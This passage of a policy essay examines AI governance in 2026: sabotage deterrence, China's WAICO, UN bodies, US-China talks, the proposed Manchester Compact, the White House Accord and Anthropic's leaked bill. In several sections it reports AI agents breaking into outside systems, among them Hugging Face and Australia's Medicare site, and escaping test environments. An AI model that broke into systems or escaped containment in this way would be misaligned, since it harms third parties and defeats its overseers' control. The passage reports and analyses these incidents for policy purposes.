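| Can the weapon act by itself? | No | Possibly |

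**Detection.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centers more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in two American administrations. Even fairly good intelligence would produce frequent mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 suspicious developments were real bids for superintelligence, analysts who recognized 90% of the real bids and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, almost three attacks in four would hit a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without deterrence. They want states to improve visibility through inspections and regular talks.

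MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but it is hard for them to threaten sabotage credibly until they can inspect. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

**A credible threat.** Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked equipment in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage delayed both countries' AI projects but stopped neither. Critics at the think tank RAND add that a threat to destroy a program may not deter a state, because giving in also means losing the program. This argument overlooks what the state would keep by giving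 in, including data centers it could use for other work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily. They also argue that the strategy can be useful without stopping a determined rival, if it makes the rival spend money on defenses or choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to buy time, but they concede much of what the strategy originally promised.

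**Known red lines.** Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is very late, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify a war. For example, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026, but no month in that period was an obvious time to attack. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the chips and large data centers that frontier training needs.

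Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has suggested that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested which attacks would count. But Wildeford and Delaney object that the same policy would also deter China from launching a cyberattack on an American AI project. A threat of sabotage works only if the victim is less willing to escalate than the attacker.

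Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later tried to quantify the argument. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%, or 39% if each estimate is raised by ten points and 15% if each is lowered by ten. These are one person's guesses, but they show how a strategy can probably fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

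### Where sabotage and the lead collide

A state cannot easily pursue both strategies. Anthropic wants a growing American lead and better protection against theft. Under MAIM, a growing lead gives China a reason to attack, and strong protection makes the attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would be left as a deterrent. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favors MAIM should stop short of the strongest cybersecurity and put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Few companies would choose to leave their most valuable product easier to steal, and thieves might be less careful with it than its owners.

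Some states may have little to lose from going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They see this as a danger of building superintelligence at all, and one that their plan would reduce. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

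Hendrycks and Khoja also want restraint and see deterrence as a route to it. The simplest form of their strategy needs no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A government that chose sabotage because it did not trust its rival to keep an agreement would therefore eventually need that rival to let inspectors in.

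## What China, the United Nations and other states ask for

Most governments could not win a race to superintelligence because they have no frontier developer in their country. Many of them ask for common rules instead. China does too, although it is the only country close enough to the United States to compete. These governments broadly agree that people should stay in control of AI. They disagree about what else an agreement should provide, and they have been vague about which limits they would accept on their own companies.

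### China's new organization

China's position has been fairly consistent since it proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese technical standards, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: each country should decide for itself how to use AI, and the United Nations should guide AI's development as a global public good. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of a plan China released at a conference in Shanghai, also calls AI a potential public good and warns of "unprecedented risk challenges".

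At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and eight more joined soon afterward. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. SESEC relays a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and population, though their share of the population is probably closer to 40%.

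According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement aims to make AI available to all, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, create a "non-discriminatory" environment for development, and address risks together. It covers only civilian AI. A council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 countries ratified and the minimum of 25 attended, 17 votes would be enough to pass a decision. The organization can start work after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that with so few members it would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

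China has no veto under these rules, so the smaller members could in theory outvote it, but they have little reason to try. Most have limited AI industries and joined partly to get training, technology and investment, much of which would come from China. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

China risks little because the agreement doesn't call for limits on training, inspections of data centers or reports of dangerous incidents. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But a binding rule would affect DeepSeek only if the Chinese government enforced it. Chinese developers have published few safety evaluations, which suggests that Beijing has not demanded much openness so far. SESEC asks whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or mainly spread Chinese-led standards, much as the Belt and Road Initiative spread Chinese-built infrastructure.

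China also wants access to chips. The phrase "non-discriminatory" is probably aimed in part at American export controls. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators and Nvidia both argue that more controls would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Both have an interest in making this argument even if the controls are working.

Beijing would therefore care a great deal about the kind of limit proposed. A cap on capability, set at the level of the best existing model, would immediately stop American companies from building more capable models but let Chinese companies keep improving theirs until they caught up. A cap on compute combined with today's export controls would keep China behind. China has good reason to accept the capability cap and reject the compute cap, while the United States has the opposite preference. An agreement would probably have to trade some access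 to chips for limits on how China uses them.

### What the UN bodies can do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled the terms of two new AI bodies: one that gathers evidence and a forum for discussion.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year term. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it currently has no mandate to meet after that.

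Neither body can make binding rules. Magliveras writes that the UN's present work on AI cannot produce hard law, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate the technology. The panel's co-chairs also chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize their evidence. This is sensible for a panel that needs both the United States and China to trust its findings, but it leaves the difficult decisions to a forum that cannot make binding ones.

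The panel's first report describes the problem clearly. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share about 10%. The size of the software tasks that agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

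Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank *capacity-building* first (helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use AI). Most other groups put safety first. A UN agreement that offered only restrictions would therefore disappoint many of the governments that had to sign it.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met in late July to discuss the results disagreed about how much Geneva had achieved. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South (mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America) to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. The United States took part at working level and gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth.

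### What leaders said in September

The tone was more urgent when leaders gathered for the General Assembly in New York two months later. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, describes three busy days:

- On Monday, September 21, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.
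- On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.
- On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

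A declaration by 22 of 193 countries is a modest start, and most of the 22 have no frontier developer to restrain. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to act at home. He called for licenses, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and a ban on selling AI in a country without meeting its basic safety requirements.

Of these, the sales ban would be the most useful to a country without frontier AI. Finland can ban OpenAI from selling a model to Finns even though it can't stop the company from training it in Texas. A ban by one small country would hardly matter to OpenAI, though a joint ban by 22 might. But a ban wouldn't hurt a developer while it used its most powerful system only for internal research, which could be the most dangerous stage.

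### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments with the most control over frontier AI, have been talking since Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese spokesman's announcement that the two presidents had agreed to hold official talks. In July, sources told Reuters that the talks would take place in September. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says they would be the two countries' first talks on AI since Trump returned to office.

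Stan reports that, before the September summit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, describes the two written statements the summit produced.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next exchange by November | An AI dialogue in November on risks and benefits |
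| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Level of detail | Doesn't define an incident | One page, with few details |

The statements match closely enough that neither government could easily deny having agreed to talk. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, the White House could report it immediately, report it a month later, or decide it was not an incident.

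China's statement also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The memorandum could be just as important for AI, because a government that discovers an intrusion may not know at first whether a rival's army or a runaway agent is responsible.

The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen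 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an offensive.

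No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, Voice of America reported in November, so nobody can settle which version the presidents meant. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December, but he gave no details.

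So far, the two countries have agreed in writing only to talk and to keep a communication channel open. They have stated their one apparent limit on the use of AI only orally, and it concerns weapons rather than the training of more capable models.

Spoken agreements still have some value. If Bessent's account is accurate, officials on both sides have a position they can write down later, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But for now the agreement has no written text that officials could show to a general who wanted to hand a decision to a machine.

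### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to turn this kind of general agreement into something more definite. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global deal, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham will host its summit in Manchester that November.

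On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter that day about the growing risks. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham was also concerned because he believed AI tools had helped someone attack the computer systems of Britain's welfare ministry a week earlier.

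He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four proposed guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

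The second and third could become real obligations fairly easily. For example, a rule might require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, or to give outside experts access to every new frontier model. The first is a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for superintelligence, and the fourth is more a hope than a rule.

None of Burnham's four guardrails specifies what should happen if a developer can't meet the first. He warned specifically about AI that builds itself, but the guardrails do not forbid it or require anyone to slow down. The compact would be much stronger if it required developers to stop when independent experts cannot confirm that people are still able to step in. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and these could fill some of the gap.

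Burnham has not yet asked for much at home either. He wants companies to be transparent and is offering them the institute's help with testing. The bill he promoted in his announcement is about cybersecurity and would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. A British law requiring outside testing of frontier models would give other governments a working example and make his request to them more credible.

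Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's reporting, lists several obstacles to agreement: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Because the G20 works by consensus, Washington could block a compact or reduce it to general principles. A "coalition of the willing", the phrase in the Greek headline, may be the realistic alternative. It could agree on tests and incident reports, but without the United States it would not cover the training of most frontier models.

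Time is the other problem. If the size of the tasks that agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow between threefold and eightfold in the year before the Manchester summit. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher four months after the summit. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his timeline could shift dramatically. An earlier meeting limited to testing and incident reports would probably be worth more than a broader text in November.

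### Sharing the risk without a vote

States without frontier AI complain that they would suffer if superintelligence went wrong, but have no vote on whether anyone builds it and no guaranteed share of the gains if it goes well.

Part of this has already happened on a small scale. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Australia is a rich country and a close American ally. A poorer country with fewer security experts might not have been told, and might never have discovered the intrusion itself.

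Görgen also objects that AI companies and the White House make the decisions in meetings without the rest of the world. This is a stronger complaint than a general wish for inclusion. People can reasonably accept a rule made without them if it protects them, but here the companies that caused the incidents are helping to decide how they will report future ones.

The usual reply is that wide membership slows agreement. The United States and China could in principle settle the most urgent limits between themselves. Adding the other 191 UN members would bring in disputes about trade, debt and development that have little to do with controlling a superintelligence. The Geneva meeting seems to support this view, since six months of consultation led to two days of fairly abstract discussion.

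How hard an agreement is to reach may depend less on the number of countries than on what it requires of them. WAICO went from a proposal to a signed treaty with 29 members in about a year, largely because it required almost nothing difficult. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights imposes legal duties, and Magliveras found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. The United States and China have also struggled to agree on limits, even in talks between just the two of them.

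One compromise would let a small group of countries set limits on training and a much larger group decide how to share the benefits. This would be faster, but the larger group would lose most of its influence once the limits were in place. Countries outside the small group would do better to settle both questions together, while the small group still needs them to join a treaty and refuse to host secret data centers or buy from developers that break the rules.

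An agreement would also place some burdens on governments that put capacity-building first. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, a university in Nairobi that wanted a cluster of 20 H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Such a government would probably ask for guaranteed access to computing power elsewhere before it accepted this rule.

Some governments are already using the rivalry between the great powers to improve their position. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO in July 2026, a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. But these countries have mostly sought technology and investment. When Ethiopia joined WAICO, its ministry spoke of the country's commitment to AI and stronger partnerships in the digital sector (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*).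 Those are reasonable aims for a developing country, but achieving them would give Ethiopia no say in whether someone else builds a superintelligence.

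## Whether companies would accept binding rules

Any agreement on superintelligence would have to restrain a handful of companies, most of them American, and several of their leaders say they want that. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day, though a company can ask for a law without expecting to be bound by it.

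Suppose that asking for a rule earns a company goodwill worth B, that the rule would cost it C, and that its request raises the chance of passage by Δp. Asking pays whenever

B > Δp × C.

Suppose a company earns goodwill worth $50 million by asking for a rule that would cost it $10 billion. It gains by asking as long as its request raises the rule's chance of passing by less than half a percentage point. The chance of passage in Washington has been low. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings running into "political intransigence" in September, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. Public appeals to Congress are therefore weak evidence that a company would accept binding rules. Its requests are better evidence when its support could decide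 the outcome, or when it doesn't expect the public to see them.

### What the companies object to

Companies most often object that a rule would leave their rivals unrestricted. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said developers "may have to pace" AI so that society has time to harden its defenses, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why none of them wants to slow down first. The objection is a good reason to refuse a promise that binds only one company, but a weak reason to refuse a law that binds them all. An American law would still not bind Chinese developers, so the objection has some merit against long delays.

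Trade secrets are a narrower problem. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors was one reason for the redactions in METR's published report, but an inspector bound by confidentiality could still read the evidence. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety plans they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the full text.

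Companies also warn that rules become outdated quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A law can take four years to pass. A regulator with the power to update the rules is the natural remedy, but companies that fear how it would use that power may not want one.

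The most technical objection is that an agreement among companies might violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to hold back their products looks very much like one. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the legal risk may deter companies even from testing safety jointly and sharing information. Anthropic later raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. An article in the legal publication Lawfare proposes *safe harbors*, which would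 legally protect defined kinds of cooperation on safety.

Antitrust law makes private coordination risky, but that is no reason for companies to oppose binding rules. Companies that slow down because a federal statute requires it are not conspiring, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a statute. The antitrust risk should make a company that sincerely wants to slow down more eager for legislation.

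### The money at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The companies will owe much of this money whether or not anyone is allowed to train a larger model.

OpenAI is less able to delay new models than companies that own profitable businesses. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At that rate, delaying its next model by one quarter would require about $11 billion more from investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Altman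 had postponed a stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That is a real concession, since public companies face more pressure from shareholders, but private investors will also want a return.

Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. The valuation is a better guide to the pressure they will face, because investors who pay that price are betting on rapid growth, and a regulator with the power to stop a model for a year would put that bet at risk.

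### The White House Accord

The companies have already accepted one set of common rules, which carries no penalties. On September 29, 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign.

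Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
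2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

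This is a sensible outline of how a well-run company would supervise dangerous work, but the accord creates no legal duty, and none of its layers limits how capable a model may become. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the third layer, for example, an auditor who assesses whether a company's controls work may find that they do what the company designed them to do, even if the design is too weak.

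The second and fourth layers depend on executives and directors who will listen to safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. A board committee could have overruled those executives. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace directors who tried to overrule him.

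Defenders disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" and said at the meeting that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and seemed to treat the work as finished. When a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said that the chief executives "love" America. He also suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, but Kanchwala found it unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force.

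Six competitors endorsed outside audits in the accord, so it would be awkward for them to oppose a law requiring such audits. But the accord doesn't show that they would accept a law allowing an auditor's findings to stop a product.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on October 16 that it had obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Four months earlier, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing and written that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the bill turned those proposals into legislative language.

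The bill would have made blocking a model difficult. The danger had to meet the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

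The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, but they would need no license and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could update the law, even though the company that drafted it worries about rules becoming outdated.

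Hashim compares the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override the parts of California's SB 53 and the newer New York and Illinois laws that govern frontier AI. Anthropic's version would also have barred states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits it with better provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

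Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", was on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, promised to revise the section on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his defense of the draft. Cimino said that the threshold came from existing California law, that a power to halt models needs a guard against abuse, and that courts already act quickly in emergencies at workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterward.

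In early December, Amodei gave a fuller answer in a post, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) reproduced in Chinese. He admitted that he had not read the draft himself, that it overrode too much state law, and that it should never have looked like a complete bill. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

| | Anthropic's public position before the leak | The leaked draft | Amodei in December |
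|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Models must meet high safety standards or come off the market | The government must prove an imminent danger in court | The government can delay or stop risky releases, preferably through a formal process |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard | Overrides the main state laws on frontier AI | Federal law is mainly a minimum |
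| Evaluators | Mandatory testing and audits | Self-certified, with no federal standards | Access like an employee's |

Amodei still defends a role for the courts, arguing that having to justify its decisions to a judge forces an agency to be rigorous, and that an agency with unlimited power over releases may become careless and approve too much. This is plausible for ordinary approvals. In an emergency, an agency could stop the model for two weeks and then defend the decision in court, which would keep the agency rigorous without leaving a dangerous system running while the case is heard.

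Anthropic also had a reason, largely unrelated to profit, to fear unchecked power. Hashim describes it as a target of "a capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz writes that the government has already halted one of its models, Fable 5, without any formal procedure. A company can sincerely want strong rules and still not trust the officials who would enforce them. But every regulated company can say that, and if lawmakers wait for officials whom Anthropic trusts, the law may come too late.

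### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks objects from the other direction, calling Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same accusation, saying that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". In August, Sacks had dismissed a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses. He predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, according to Fortune (2026).

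When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to slow down by themselves. Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather let people sue companies for the harm their products do. The European Union has chosen a similar approach for ordinary software, applying strict product liability from December 9, 2026, so that victims need not prove the maker was careless. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents they could pay for. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay the full damages.

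The economic logic behind the charge is sound. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year for audits. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A large company might welcome such a rule even if the audits were useless.

Anthropic replies that it tries to exempt smaller competitors. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same audit would cost at most 4% of revenue. A limit on the best models would also hold back the leaders while others caught up. This largely answers the charge for start-ups, but Anthropic's serious rivals are not start-ups. For example, a company that runs its models on its own servers could easily obey a law requiring every developer to be able to shut its models down, but one that publishes its weights could not. Safety might still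 justify the law, so harm to a rival doesn't prove a bad motive.

Sacks's praise for the accord is hard to reconcile with his objection. Under the accord, six of the largest AI companies meet to write the industry's standards, and no regulator or smaller competitor is required to be present. That gives incumbents more influence over the rules than a public agency would give them.

### How companies have treated real legislation

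A company that calls for regulation may still oppose a particular bill, as OpenAI did. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

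Amodei described that fight from the inside in a December post. He judged that the bill would fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and found that all of them hated it far more than most legislation. He spent weeks drafting alternatives and trying to soften the industry's opposition. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict, so Anthropic sent a cautiously supportive letter and he called the governor. Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as the reasonable one, but his description of the others fits their public opposition.

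SB 53, the milder law that followed in 2025, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Amodei, Anthropic wanted a stronger version, but the bill's author had to compromise until another large company would at least stay neutral. He says the law then helped Anthropic promote stronger bills in five other states, and claims the company played a key role in Illinois. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

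OpenAI has also moved toward existing state law. In June 2026, its *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that democratic processes should decide how to govern frontier AI. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes one of the blueprint's proposals as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This proposal is easier for companies to accept because it would extend rules that already exist.

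AI companies and executives are funding opposing sides in elections. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, was starting with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and Amodei says it did so partly to counter Leading the Future. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position. But he also signed OpenAI's November call for shared limits, and a lawmaker deciding whether to propose such limits might reasonably give more weight to the fund than to the call.

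The new state laws cost AI companies little, whether they comply or not. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, which is $1 million in less than 11 minutes. A company's acceptance of such a law is weak evidence of how it would respond to one that could halt a training run.

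European law is more demanding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.5 billion. In 2025, the Commission offered developers a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, after the companies' agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If the two companies adopt that argument, they will be resisting oversight of the stage of development they call most dangerous.

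### Evidence of what a company wants

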